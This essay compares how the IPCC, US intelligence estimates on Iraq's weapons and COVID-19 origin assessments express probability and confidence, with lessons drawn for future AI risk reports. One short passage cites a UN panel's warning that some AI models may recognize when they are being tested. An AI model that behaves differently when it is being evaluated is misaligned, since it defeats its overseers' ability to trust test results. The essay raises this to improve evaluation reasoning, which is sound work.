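Neither of the two AI bodies ties its words for probability to percentages, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has done so for years. Two UN agencies founded the IPCC in 1988, and it reviews published climate research for governments. Its three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. Each writes a long report with a short Summary for Policymakers, and all three are meant to follow the same 2010 rules on uncertainty.

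### Evidence, agreement and confidence

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, ask each team of authors to rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. The team also rates the agreement on the finding as low, medium or high. It then uses both ratings to assign a confidence level of very low, low, medium, high or very high.

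Two teams could give different confidence levels to the same combination of evidence and agreement, although more evidence and more agreement should go with more confidence. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team reports those two ratings without a confidence level. Teams should present findings with low confidence only on matters of major concern, and explain why they included them.

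American intelligence analysts also base their confidence on the quality of the evidence, but their readers usually have to take the analysts' word for what the sources are worth. Readers of an IPCC report can look up the studies and see whether the researchers agree. Each chapter must also give a "traceable account" of the evidence and agreement behind its key findings. Agreement among experts is less useful in intelligence, where only one agency may have the source. It can also mislead in science if the experts all rely on the same few papers, which is why Mastrandrea and colleagues consider evidence strongest when several independent lines of research point the same way.

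Likelihood has a separate scale. Three of its terms are extras that authors may use when appropriate.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| virtually certain | 99–100% |
| extremely likely (extra) | 95–100% |
| very likely | 90–100% |
| likely | 66–100% |
| more likely than not (extra) | above 50–100% |
| about as likely as not | 33–66% |
| unlikely | 0–33% |
| very unlikely | 0–10% |
| extremely unlikely (extra) | 0–5% |
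| exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors should normally use these terms only for findings in which they have high or very high confidence, and then they do not have to state the confidence. This mostly avoids the problem of the analyst who thinks an invasion is almost certain but has low confidence in that judgment.

How precise the authors should be depends on what they know. If they cannot tell whether something will rise or fall, they should explain what it depends on and give no confidence level. If they know the direction of a change but not its size, they may state their confidence in the direction. If they can put a probability on an outcome, they use the likelihood scale, and if they know the whole range of probabilities, they should show it. The UN panel on AI took a similar approach when it named the conditions for a loss of human control but gave no probability. The climate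 rules would also have required it to rate the evidence and the agreement among experts.

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down an assessment before discussion starts. Kent asked the members of his board for their odds on Yugoslavia only after they had issued the estimate.

In *Confident, likely, or both*, Janzwood notes that critics found the rules inconsistently applied in the IPCC's fifth assessment, published in 2013 and 2014. The distinctions between the scales for evidence and agreement, confidence, and likelihood also remained unclear. The IPCC defines confidence better than the American agencies do, but its authors still have to work out when to use each scale.

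### The same odds on two scales

Suppose experts think a river has a 60 percent chance of carrying less water in summer by 2050 and a 97 percent chance of being warmer. The IPCC and American intelligence analysts would word these findings differently.

| Finding | IPCC | Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Less water, 60% | "about as likely as not" or "more likely than not" | "likely" or "probable" |
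| Warmer water, 97% | "very likely" or "extremely likely" | "almost certain" or "nearly certain" |

At 60 percent, an analyst can write that the river is "likely" to carry less water, but an IPCC author cannot, because the IPCC's "likely" starts at about 66 percent. The IPCC author can choose "about as likely as not," which suggests even odds, or "more likely than not," which shows which way the experts lean. For the warmer water, both of the IPCC's expressions are correct, but "extremely likely" is more informative because its range is narrower.

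A careful official who knows the IPCC's scale would read the analyst's "likely" as odds of at least two to one. An equally careful official who knows Directive 203 would take the IPCC's "very likely" to mean 80 to 95 percent, a range that excludes the actual figure. A future scale for AI reports would add to this confusion if it used the same words with a third set of ranges.

The scales also differ at the ends. Directive 203 has no term for probabilities below 1 percent, which the IPCC calls "exceptionally unlikely". Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to report improbable outcomes because severe or irreversible ones can matter a great deal. The same practice would be useful in a report on AI catastrophes only if its authors had grounds for choosing between 1 percent and 10 percent.

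### Approval line by line

Governments comment on the IPCC's drafts and then meet to approve each Summary for Policymakers line by line and by consensus. Scientists who wrote the underlying chapters attend and must confirm that any change is consistent with those chapters. The governments accept the long report as a whole without negotiating its wording.

The best-known change came in Madrid in November 1995, when delegates were approving the physical science summary for the second assessment. The scientists wanted to write that the balance of evidence suggested an "appreciable" human influence on the global climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected. The meeting tried many alternatives before settling on "discernible", which the IPCC's chairman, Bert Bolin, proposed.

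"Discernible" is the weaker word, since an influence can be detectable without being large. But governments that depended on selling oil had now agreed in writing that people were affecting the climate, and they could not easily deny it in later negotiations. The main argument for government approval is that a minister cannot dismiss a text that the minister's own delegation accepted sentence by sentence. Governments have since approved much stronger sentences, including the statement in the 2021 summary on the physical science that it is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. That finding has no likelihood term attached, which the 2010 rules allow when the evidence is overwhelming.

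Critics reply that governments also use the process to remove findings they dislike. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped to lead a chapter on international cooperation, complained about this in an open letter after the April 2014 approval meeting in Berlin. Delegates accepted the summary's section on that subject only after the authors deleted about three-quarters of its text. Stavins did not think the delegates behaved improperly, because their job was to protect their governments' interests, but he thought the process put the scientists in an impossible position.

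Both arguments seem right, but for different kinds of finding. The physical science is now so strong that a government has little to gain from disputing it, whereas conclusions about treaties and national policies concern matters that governments are negotiating. Much of what an AI report would cover, such as export controls or rules for developers, resembles these policy conclusions.

The approved summary also doesn't show who objected. If a government blocks a sentence in an IPCC summary, the text has no record of it, whereas an American agency that disagrees with an intelligence estimate puts its name to a footnote. Readers can still compare the IPCC summary with the chapters, which governments cannot rewrite. After the Berlin meeting, for example, anyone could read the full chapter on international cooperation. The President cannot read a paragraph deleted from an intelligence estimate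 unless someone shows him the draft.

### How readers in 24 countries understood the words

A scale helps only if readers know what the words mean. David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, and three colleagues tested this in a study that *Nature Climate Change* published in April 2014. They collected almost 11,000 valid responses in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and estimated the intended probability, with a lower and an upper bound.

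The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group saw the sentences as the IPCC had printed them and could consult its table of terms. The other saw the numerical range inside the sentence, for example "very likely (greater than 90%)". In every sample, people interpreted the IPCC's terms as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Fordham University reported that the vast majority read "very likely" as around 70 percent.

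Putting numbers beside the words raised the share of readings that matched the IPCC's meaning from 27 to 40 percent, Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net. The gain was largest for the extreme terms, where the share roughly doubled, from 16 to 32 percent for "very unlikely" and from 19 to 37 percent for "very likely". For the two middle terms, it rose from a little under 40 percent to between 43 and 48 percent.

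Most readers gave an estimate outside the range even when it was in front of them. Budescu told SciDev.Net that some participants may have let their own opinion of the event influence their answers, although the researchers had asked them not to. Readers would probably do the same with AI, since many have strong views about it.

Two Indian scientists who worked on the IPCC's 2014 report disagreed about whether to change the format. Shreekant Gupta thought the panel should consider the study carefully if it wanted to get its message across. N. H. Ravindranath saw no need, because policymakers from 195 countries had been at the launch and none had raised a serious objection. He may be right about the delegates, whom Budescu's group did not test, but other people use these reports too. The lack of objections is also weak evidence that the delegates understood the report, since the signatories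 of the Yugoslavia estimate all accepted "serious possibility" while disagreeing about what it meant.

Budescu would also change the scale itself. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, used the answers of American participants to derive ranges closer to how people naturally understand the terms. "Very likely" begins at 65 percent in one version and 75 percent in another. Between 41 and 50 percent of the interpretations in the British and Australian samples fell within the new ranges, compared with about 26 percent for the IPCC's. Some of this gain comes simply from the ranges being wider. Wider ranges also make it harder for an author to distinguish 70 percent from 95 percent, unless the number also appears. Budescu therefore recommends printing a range with every term and letting authors narrow it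 when the evidence allows.

Readers of different languages interpreted the terms more similarly when the numbers were in the sentence, which may be the most useful result for a text read in many languages. A translator has to choose a word for "likely" that may be stronger or weaker than the English one, but "66–100%" does not change. A table in an annex is not enough, since the first group had one and still misread the words. An AI report for 193 governments would do better to put the numbers in each key sentence, including in any summary or press release that quotes it.

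Some words for low probabilities can also make scientists seem to disagree. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants. In one, 481 British residents imagined a discussion in which a scientist called a temperature rise either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". Participants gave the two expressions similar odds, on average 24 and 19 percent. But 48 percent of those who read "unlikely" thought the scientist was disagreeing with the others, compared with 22 percent for "a small possibility". In another experiment, participants inferred more agreement among scientists from the range "10–33%" than from "unlikely".

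The researchers tested British residents on climate forecasts, so the result may not hold for other people or subjects. It is still a problem for anyone who writes about improbable catastrophes. A panel may write that a disaster is "unlikely" because all its members put it at 15 percent, and some readers will conclude that the members disagree. Printing the number would help here too, as would stating how far the experts agree.

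### Glaciers that would disappear by 2035

Both the authors and the reviewers missed the IPCC's most famous mistake. In 2007 its working group on the effects of climate change wrote that the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner is very high". The next sentence contradicted this by predicting that they would shrink by only 80 percent by the same year, from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometers. The starting figure was also far too large, since the Himalayan glaciers cover only about 33,000 square kilometers.

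Banerjee and Collins (2010), in *Anatomy of IPCC's Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers and Year 2035*, traced the paragraph to a 1999 article in *Down to Earth*, an Indian environmental magazine. The figure of 500,000 square kilometers came from a paper by the Russian glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov, who was writing about all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions. He gave the year as 2350, but the magazine printed 2035. The IPCC cited a report by the environmental group WWF, which did not contain the 500,000 figure.

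An arithmetic error showed that the IPCC's text had come from the magazine rather than the WWF report. One glacier had retreated 2,840 meters in 121 years, or about 23 meters a year. The magazine had divided by 21 years instead and got 135 meters a year. The IPCC's table had the same wrong number, while the WWF report had the right one.

The authors had received warnings. Georg Kaser, a glaciologist who worked on the IPCC's physical science report, says he alerted the panel in 2006. A reviewer, David Saltz, pointed out that the two sentences contradicted each other, and Japan's government questioned the probability in two comments. The authors replied that they had made appropriate revisions, but they only added "likely" before "shrink" and left the stronger claim unchanged. "The likelihood is very high" sounded like a term from the IPCC's scale but was not one, and the *Sunday Times* told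 its readers that it meant more than 90 percent.

Graham Cogley, a Canadian geographer, was among the first to investigate the claim. In November 2009, apparently at Cogley's request, Kaser scanned an unpublished report that the magazine had cited as the source of the 2035 date and put it online. The report contained nothing like the magazine's quotation. Outsiders could find the mistake because they could read every source, but by then the claim had been in print for nearly three years.

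In a statement on January 20, 2010, the panel's leaders admitted that a paragraph in the 938-page report relied on "poorly substantiated estimates" and that its authors had not properly applied the panel's standards of evidence (IPCC, 2010). The statement did not mention the year 2035. *Climate change authority admits mistake* (MIT Technology Review, 2010) reports that Christopher Field, who by then led the working group, had to confirm that the statement referred to the 2035 claim. The panel's leaders also defended as robust the general conclusion in their shorter synthesis report that glaciers would lose mass faster during the century.

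Government approval did not protect the panel from this error, which the leaders' statement placed in the long report and its technical summary. Governments do not review either document line by line.

In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. According to Skeptical Science, a website on climate research, the reviewers found that the IPCC had taken more than a month to respond to the glacier error and had not explicitly retracted it. The council's report, *Climate change assessments* (2010), urged the panel to be more open about how it selects authors and evidence, prepare to respond quickly to crises, and make its working groups describe uncertainty more consistently. The 2010 guidance note took up some of these recommendations. The IPCC also considered a protocol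 for dealing with errors in its earlier reports.

The IPCC gave new figures for the Himalayan glaciers in its next assessment. According to Scientific American's *IPCC Finally Acknowledges Its "Himalayan Blunder"*, the panel now expected them to shrink by 45 percent by 2100 if the average global temperature rose by 1.8 degrees Celsius, and by 68 percent if it rose by 3.7 degrees.

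## The 2002 US estimate on Iraq's weapons and the UN inspectors

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies wrote an estimate of Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Almost nobody outside the government could check it, whereas outsiders could trace the IPCC's glacier error because they could read the sources behind it. The agencies were wrong on nearly every major point, and the United States and its allies invaded Iraq less than six months later. But UN inspectors examined some of the same evidence that winter and publicly reported their findings to the Security Council, so readers can compare how the two groups handled the same questions.

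### The senators' request

In September 2002 Congress was debating whether to approve an attack on Iraq. US intelligence agencies had last written a full joint assessment of Iraq's weapons in December 2000, and they had never devoted a National Intelligence Estimate to the subject. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of its 2004 report on the intelligence failure, Senator Richard Durbin wrote to George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, on September 9. He asked for an estimate and an unclassified summary, so that the public could understand the issue. Bob Graham, who chaired the committee, sent a similar request the next day, and Dianne Feinstein and Carl Levin sent theirs by September 17.

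At a hearing that day, Senator Richard Lugar complained that the President was having to do without an estimate. Tenet answered that he gave the President intelligence in person six mornings a week. Those meetings may have been enough for the President, but the senators did not attend them and would soon have to vote. The estimate therefore had at least two audiences, the President and the Senate, with separate decisions to make, even before the agencies wrote anything for the public.

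The official in charge finished the estimate in three weeks, although such work normally takes months. Analysts took much of the text from earlier papers. One analyst from the State Department's intelligence bureau told the committee that he had never seen an estimate coordinated this way. He said the agencies had not made the key judgments, the summary at the front, match the full text, which worried him because many people read only the summary.

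The committee nevertheless concluded that more time would have corrected only minor inaccuracies. Many analysts had told it that their main judgments would have stayed the same. The analysts were not neutral judges of their own work, but one dispute supports their claim. The agencies had argued for more than a year about why Iraq was buying aluminum tubes, and the main parties had not changed their minds.

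### High confidence and named dissents

The White House declassified the estimate's summary in July 2003. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) lists the agencies' confidence in selected judgments. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for weapons and could compare some of these judgments with the facts.

| Judgment in the estimate | Stated confidence | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
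|---|---|---|
| Iraq has banned chemical and biological weapons and missiles | High | Missiles that exceeded UN limits, but no biological stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones |
| Iraq is continuing, and in some areas expanding, its weapons programs | High | No nuclear program after 1991 and no credible sign of renewed chemical production |
| Iraq has no nuclear weapon yet but is likely to have one by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | No attempt to rebuild the nuclear program after 1991 |

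The agencies had low confidence in their ability to judge when Saddam Hussein would use weapons of mass destruction, whether he would secretly attack the United States, and whether he would share such weapons with al-Qaeda. These questions were mysteries in Joseph Nye's sense because they depended on decisions Saddam might not have made yet, and the agencies were honest about their uncertainty. Their worst mistakes were about secrets, which were facts that some Iraqis knew and could have told them.

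The analysts also had high confidence that they were "not detecting portions of these weapons programs", though they wrote in the same summary that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programs.

The high confidence about biological weapons rested largely on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. He invented a claim that Iraq was producing biological agents in mobile facilities and told it to a foreign intelligence service, which would not let the Americans question him directly. The US Defense Department circulated almost 100 reports from him, which made the evidence look more extensive than it was.

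Agencies recorded their dissent even though the estimate was secret. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) wrote that Iraq's activities did not "add up to a compelling case" that it was pursuing a comprehensive effort to get nuclear weapons, and it refused to predict when Iraq might have one. The Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program but thought the aluminum tubes Iraq sought were probably not part of it. The head of Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was developing unmanned aircraft mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons, because their small size suggested they were for reconnaissance.

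The estimate identified who dissented and why, which is more than readers get from either of the AI reports. The President could see that the department with the nuclear experts disagreed with the CIA about the most important piece of nuclear evidence.

But the dissents don't record all of the disagreement. An INR analyst told the Senate committee that he had also disagreed about the unmanned aircraft. When the staff asked why he had not joined the Air Force's footnote, he said it was probably an example of how fast the process moved.

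The Department of Energy's position was also odd, because it rejected the main evidence for a revived nuclear program, Iraq's purchase of aluminum tubes, but still accepted the conclusion. Its analyst told a presidential commission that no one had pressured the department, but also that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq wasn't rebuilding the program. A reader who counted agencies would have found only INR opposed to the conclusion. The majority that thought the tubes were for centrifuges included the agencies that intercept communications and analyze satellite images, neither of which specializes in centrifuges.

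The summary contains no dissent from the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, because every agency assumed that it did.

### The public white paper

On October 4, a week before Congress voted, the CIA published the white paper, an unclassified version of the estimate. In the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004), Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller compared it with the declassified parts of the secret text. Some changes presumably protected sources, but others made the agencies seem more certain and more united than they were.

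| Subject | Secret estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programs | "We judge that Iraq has continued" them | "Iraq has continued" them |
| Chemical weapons | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" |
| Disagreement | Names the agencies that dissent and explains why | "Most analysts assess" or "most analysts believe" |
| Confidence | A list of high, moderate and low ratings | No ratings |
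| Delivery of biological agents | By bombs, missiles, aerial sprayers and covert operatives | The same, "including potentially against the US Homeland" |

The white paper omitted "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings. It also left out the admission that the agencies lacked specific information, and the judgment that Saddam seemed for now to be avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States. It explained only once why "some" analysts disagreed. It stated that all intelligence experts agreed that Iraq was "seeking nuclear weapons", although INR had concluded only that Iraq was making a limited effort to acquire related capabilities.

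Mathews and Miller note that a few omissions made the white paper less alarming. For example, it left out the claim that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents. So the omissions were not a consistent attempt to frighten readers, but that does not excuse them. Congress voted on the use of force the month the white paper came out, and the public could not know how many experts disagreed or which ones.

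The secret estimate's summary had already left out some of the caveats in the full text. A CIA biological weapons analyst told the Senate committee that the summary's plain statement that Baghdad "has" chemical and biological weapons was less accurate than the body of the text. She would have added "we assess". The white paper condensed the summary and left out more caveats. Any public report with chapters, a summary and a press release can lose caveats in the same way, but its readers can check the chapters. The CIA kept the estimate almost entirely secret even after the war. When it released a copy in June 2004, only 14 of the 93 pages contained text, according to the National Security Archive (2004), a research group that requests government documents.

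### The aluminum tubes

Most agencies called Iraq's pursuit of high-strength aluminum tubes "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its nuclear program. Iraq could have made the tubes into rotors, the cylinders in a gas centrifuge that spin uranium gas to concentrate the type of uranium a bomb needs. It could also have used them as the bodies of small artillery rockets.

The dispute began in 2001, when the agencies obtained samples of the tubes from a shipment bound for Iraq. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, supported the CIA by reporting that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. The Department of Energy thought they were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely meant for an 81-millimeter rocket called the Nasser.

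The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its 2005 report, explains how the agencies could have settled what the tubes were for. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and alloy as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to international inspectors in 1996. The Department of Energy had circulated the dimensions within the government in August 2001, but the Army center's two main rocket analysts said they did not know them and had never received the department's papers. A CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the CIA refused in early September 2002 because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

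Government laboratories tested the tubes and found that they could be used to enrich uranium, but not well. A centrifuge that Iraq had built with German help before 1991 was four to five times as effective as one made from these tubes would have been. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker machines to make one bomb a year. Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 of them, and the Department of Energy pointed out that no country secretly pursuing a bomb had ever run that many. The estimate also described the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as suspiciously high. An American manufacturer quoted the department $19.27 a tube, even without the tight tolerances Iraq had asked for.

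Secrecy made these mistakes harder to catch, but the commission mostly blamed the analysts' work. The question was about facts that were "known or knowable" and did not require a prediction. An open scientific review would have suited it because a rocket engineer could have quickly compared the tubes with the 1996 declaration.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, came close to conducting such a review. Its inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, four years after inspections ended. Its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council on January 27, 2003, in a statement titled *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, that the tubes appeared consistent with rockets and were unsuitable for centrifuges unless Iraq modified them. On February 14 the IAEA was still investigating and had asked Iraq to explain why it wanted such tight tolerances.

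By March 7 the IAEA could explain the tubes' tolerances. It had assembled international experts in centrifuge manufacturing, who studied Iraqi designs, purchase records and committee minutes. Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. Their early copies were not very successful, and several committees changed the specifications over the years. ElBaradei concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them in centrifuges.

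The inspectors' checking was open in that their findings and reasons were public. But the Iraqi records were not public, and the inspectors had access that no outside scientist would have had.

The Iraq Survey Group later agreed with the UN inspectors that the aluminum tubes were for rockets, but some details did not fit neatly. In the months before the war, Iraq was accepting lower-quality local tubes for the same rockets while still trying to buy better ones abroad. The investigators attributed this mostly to bureaucracy and fear. Some engineers had asked for tight specifications so that they would appear to be fixing the rockets' inaccuracy. An analyst in Washington could hardly have guessed that, so the initial suspicion about the tubes was reasonable.

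### The Niger documents

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports about a deal for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. One purportedly gave the "verbatim text" of an agreement for 500 tons. The agencies wrote in the estimate that Iraq was "vigorously trying to procure" uranium, though they could not confirm that it had received any. They left the claim out of the key judgments, and the State Department's intelligence bureau called it "highly dubious" in an annex. A CIA nuclear analyst later told the Senate committee that he wished they had added a caveat to the main text.

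On October 9, 2002, days after the agencies finished the estimate, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a set of documents about the supposed deal. That month INR warned other agencies that it seriously doubted the documents were authentic. The CIA's weapons analysts did not ask for copies until several months later, and the agency kept answering officials' questions as before. In January 2003 the analysts cited Iraq's search for African uranium in a paper for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff without mentioning the doubts. On January 28 President George W. Bush repeated the claim in his State of the Union address, attributing it to the British government.

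The day before, ElBaradei had told the Security Council that the IAEA did not have enough information about the reports of uranium purchases and asked for more. The agency had received some by February 14. On March 7 he announced that the documents were not authentic. His staff had compared them with real letters from Niger's government, and outside experts agreed. The forgers used a faulty letterhead, misspelled words and cited an outdated law. They also dated a meeting "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

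The American government had held the documents for about five months, but the inspectors seem to have needed about three weeks to find the errors. One error could be found with a calendar, and the inspectors did not use secret methods. They were quicker because they checked whether the documents were authentic and could ask both governments involved. They still depended on other states for the documents, and a government that wanted people to keep believing the story could have withheld them.

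The CIA agreed with ElBaradei in a report four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. It did not formally recall the three original reports until early April, after the war had begun.

ElBaradei said only that these specific allegations were unfounded, and the forgery did not prove that Iraq had never looked for uranium. The Senate committee later judged it reasonable for analysts to think Iraq "may have been seeking uranium from Africa", as quoted in a senator's speech in the Congressional Record. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had done so after 1991. It did find that an Iraqi embassy turned down a Ugandan businessman's offer of uranium in 2001 because of UN sanctions.

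### How missing evidence came to look like proof

Iraq had fooled the same agencies before. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War of 1991 they learned that it had come much closer than almost anyone expected. They had also estimated that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 liters of biological agent. In 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law defected, Iraq admitted to making more than 30,000 liters.

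Analysts reasonably concluded from this that Iraq might have weapons they could not see. They had little new evidence after 1998, when Saddam's obstruction led to the end of inspections. In 1999 they noted that they had no specific sign of a renewed nuclear program, but that the inspectors' absence gave Iraq an opportunity to restart one. The commission found that the assumption that Iraq was hiding weapons gradually became more firmly held, and analysts began to require evidence that Iraq did not have them.

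Some analysts even counted contrary evidence in their favor. When Iraq explained that the tubes were for rockets, the Army center called this "a poorly disguised cover story". Any explanation from Iraq, true or false, would have strengthened the analysts' view.

A calculation with invented numbers shows the mistake. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Iraq has a secret program, and that satellites and spies would miss it nine times out of ten. If they find nothing, the analyst's estimate should fall to about 57 percent. Suppose instead that inspectors can visit factories, read files and question engineers, and would miss it only three times out of ten. If they find nothing, the estimate should fall from 60 percent to about 31 percent. Finding nothing lowers the chance of a program in both cases, because a search is more likely to find nothing in a country without one.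 The better the search, the more it lowers the chance.

The UN panel on AI has warned that some models may recognize when they are being tested. Anyone who treats a model's good behavior as a sign that it is hiding something has the same problem as the analysts of Iraq's aluminum tubes, and no test could reassure them. It is better to ask how likely the test was to catch bad behavior if the model was capable of it.

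Iraq's leaders may not have expected that concealment would also keep them from proving the truth when they finally said they had no weapons. Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons in 1991 without leaving good records, and only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to destroy stocks and stop work.

### The Security Council on March 7, 2003

By his March report, ElBaradei's inspectors had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. Hans Blix, who led the separate UN commission for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, was less conclusive. According to the United Nations (2003) record of the meeting, his inspectors had found no underground weapons facilities and no evidence of the mobile biological laboratories, but he needed more staff to check road traffic. He said verifying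 Iraq's disarmament would take "not years, nor weeks, but months", even if Iraq cooperated actively.

Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, replied to ElBaradei that in 1991 the IAEA had been "just days away from determining that Iraq did not have a nuclear program" (White House, 2003), and he urged the inspectors to be cautious. He also disputed the finding on the tubes, citing evidence from a European country that unguided rockets did not need such tight tolerances.

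The objection about 1991 was reasonable, because the inspectors had missed a large nuclear program then. But from 1991 to 1998 they destroyed or removed Iraq's nuclear equipment and materials, and they came to know the program far better. Finding nothing in 2003 was therefore stronger evidence that there was nothing to find.

Powell also thought the Council had to decide whether Iraq's leaders had chosen to disarm, a question that ElBaradei's finding about rockets could not settle. In February he had reminded the Council that it had placed the burden of proof on Iraq, and he said, in another White House (2003) transcript, "Inspectors are inspectors; they are not detectives." Security Council resolution 1441 required Iraq to cooperate immediately, unconditionally and actively, and Powell thought its leaders' slow concessions showed that they had not chosen to disarm. The foreign ministers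 of France, Germany and Russia heard the same reports and concluded that inspections were working and should continue.

The inspectors' reports did not change the decision, though they were right about the tubes and the Niger documents. The inspectors could not yet report on chemical and biological weapons with the same certainty, and the American government did not want to wait for months. Its secret sources also still gave it an advantage, since other governments could not check its claims. The invasion began less than two weeks after the meeting.

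A public international assessment can be accurate and fast and still fail to influence a government that has other reasons for its choice. Governments that opposed the war could still cite the inspectors' reports, and later investigators had a dated record of who had been right, which made it harder to claim that no one could have known.

### Two inquiries and the new standards

The Senate Intelligence Committee's July 2004 report criticized the CIA for not examining the Niger documents sooner and found that the estimate had "overstated what the intelligence community knew" about Iraq's search for uranium. It called the Army center's work on the tubes a "serious lapse". The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reports that the committee devoted a section to the white paper and concluded that the intelligence community had misrepresented its own judgments by removing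 the caveats. The committee also thought the agencies should have started an estimate on Iraq without waiting for senators to ask.

The presidential commission, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, reported in March 2005. It had access to all the documents the agencies had used. It blamed the agencies for relying on assumptions, for not checking their sources, and above all for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had. It did not blame them for suspecting Iraq, or for failing to learn what only a few Iraqis knew. It also criticized the President's daily intelligence brief, in which several short articles on one topic could look like confirmation even when they all relied on the same source.

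The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, and the analysts all denied that it had. That finding may be right about direct pressure, but the Department of Energy's reluctance to contradict the main conclusion before a war suggests that people can adjust their views without anyone asking them to.

Congress passed its intelligence reform law in December 2004, between the two reports. The law led to Directive 203, and several of the directive's standards address the reports' criticisms. Under the directive, the estimate would have had to show how much it depended on Curveball. It would also have had to explain why the agencies now wrote that Iraq *had* biological weapons, after writing in earlier papers that it *could* have them.

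Rules about the estimate's form would not have been enough, since it already contained confidence ratings, named dissents and an admission that information was missing. The agencies had no equivalent of ElBaradei's experts, who could ask Iraq for its engineering records and had to defend their conclusions before governments that disagreed. The CIA's analysts eventually accepted that the tubes had most likely been for rockets, but by March 2005, two years after the inspectors said so in public, the CIA had still not published a reassessment.

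## The origin of COVID-19: secret estimates and a WHO panel on one question

The UN inspectors in Iraq could visit factories and question engineers because the Security Council had ordered Iraq to cooperate. No international body had such power over China after December 2019, when the first known cases of COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan. American intelligence agencies and a panel of scientists advising the World Health Organization (WHO) have both tried to establish how the virus, SARS-CoV-2, first infected people, but neither had the evidence to settle the question. The panel published its findings in *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025).

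There are two main explanations for the origin of COVID-19. The first patient may have caught the virus from an animal in ordinary life, perhaps on a farm or at a market, or a researcher may have caught it at work. Suspicion of a research accident has mostly fallen on the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studies bat coronaviruses. Newspapers usually call the second explanation the "lab leak" theory, but the agencies and the WHO panel also include in it a scientist who catches a natural virus while collecting samples from animals in the field.

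### Eight agencies and three answers

In 2021, President Joe Biden asked the U.S. intelligence agencies to update their judgment, and they spent 90 days on it. They published a two-page summary in August and a much longer version, *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* (2021), in October.

The agencies all judged that China had not developed the virus as a weapon, that the first infection happened no later than November 2019, and that Chinese officials had not known about the virus before the outbreak. Most agencies also thought, with low confidence, that nobody had genetically engineered it, while two thought there was too little evidence to say. All of them considered both explanations plausible.

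Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council thought, with low confidence, that an animal had most likely infected the first patient. One agency thought, with moderate confidence, that a laboratory-associated incident was more likely. Analysts at three other agencies could not agree on which explanation to favor.

The analysts who favored an animal origin pointed out that earlier coronavirus outbreaks had started that way. Far more hunters, farmers and traders than scientists handle wild animals in China. Nobody had found an infected source animal, but in past outbreaks the search had often taken years and sometimes failed. The analysts who favored a research accident stressed that the institute's staff had worked with coronaviruses under inadequate safety conditions. They also noted that the first clusters occurred only in Wuhan, while the virus's closest known relatives came from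 bats in Yunnan Province. Researchers carrying samples could have brought the virus to Wuhan, but so could the animal trade.

In June 2021 analysts from across the agencies spent two days checking each piece of reporting against both explanations. Most of it fitted both, and they did not find the rest credible. Evidence that fits both explanations barely changes the odds. For example, several researchers at the institute had been ill in autumn 2019. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst starts at even odds and thinks the chance of some such illness was 80 percent without an accident and 95 percent with one. Learning about the illnesses should raise the analyst's estimate of an accident from 50 percent to about 54 percent. The agencies called the illnesses "not diagnostic", which means roughly that they do little to show which explanation is right.

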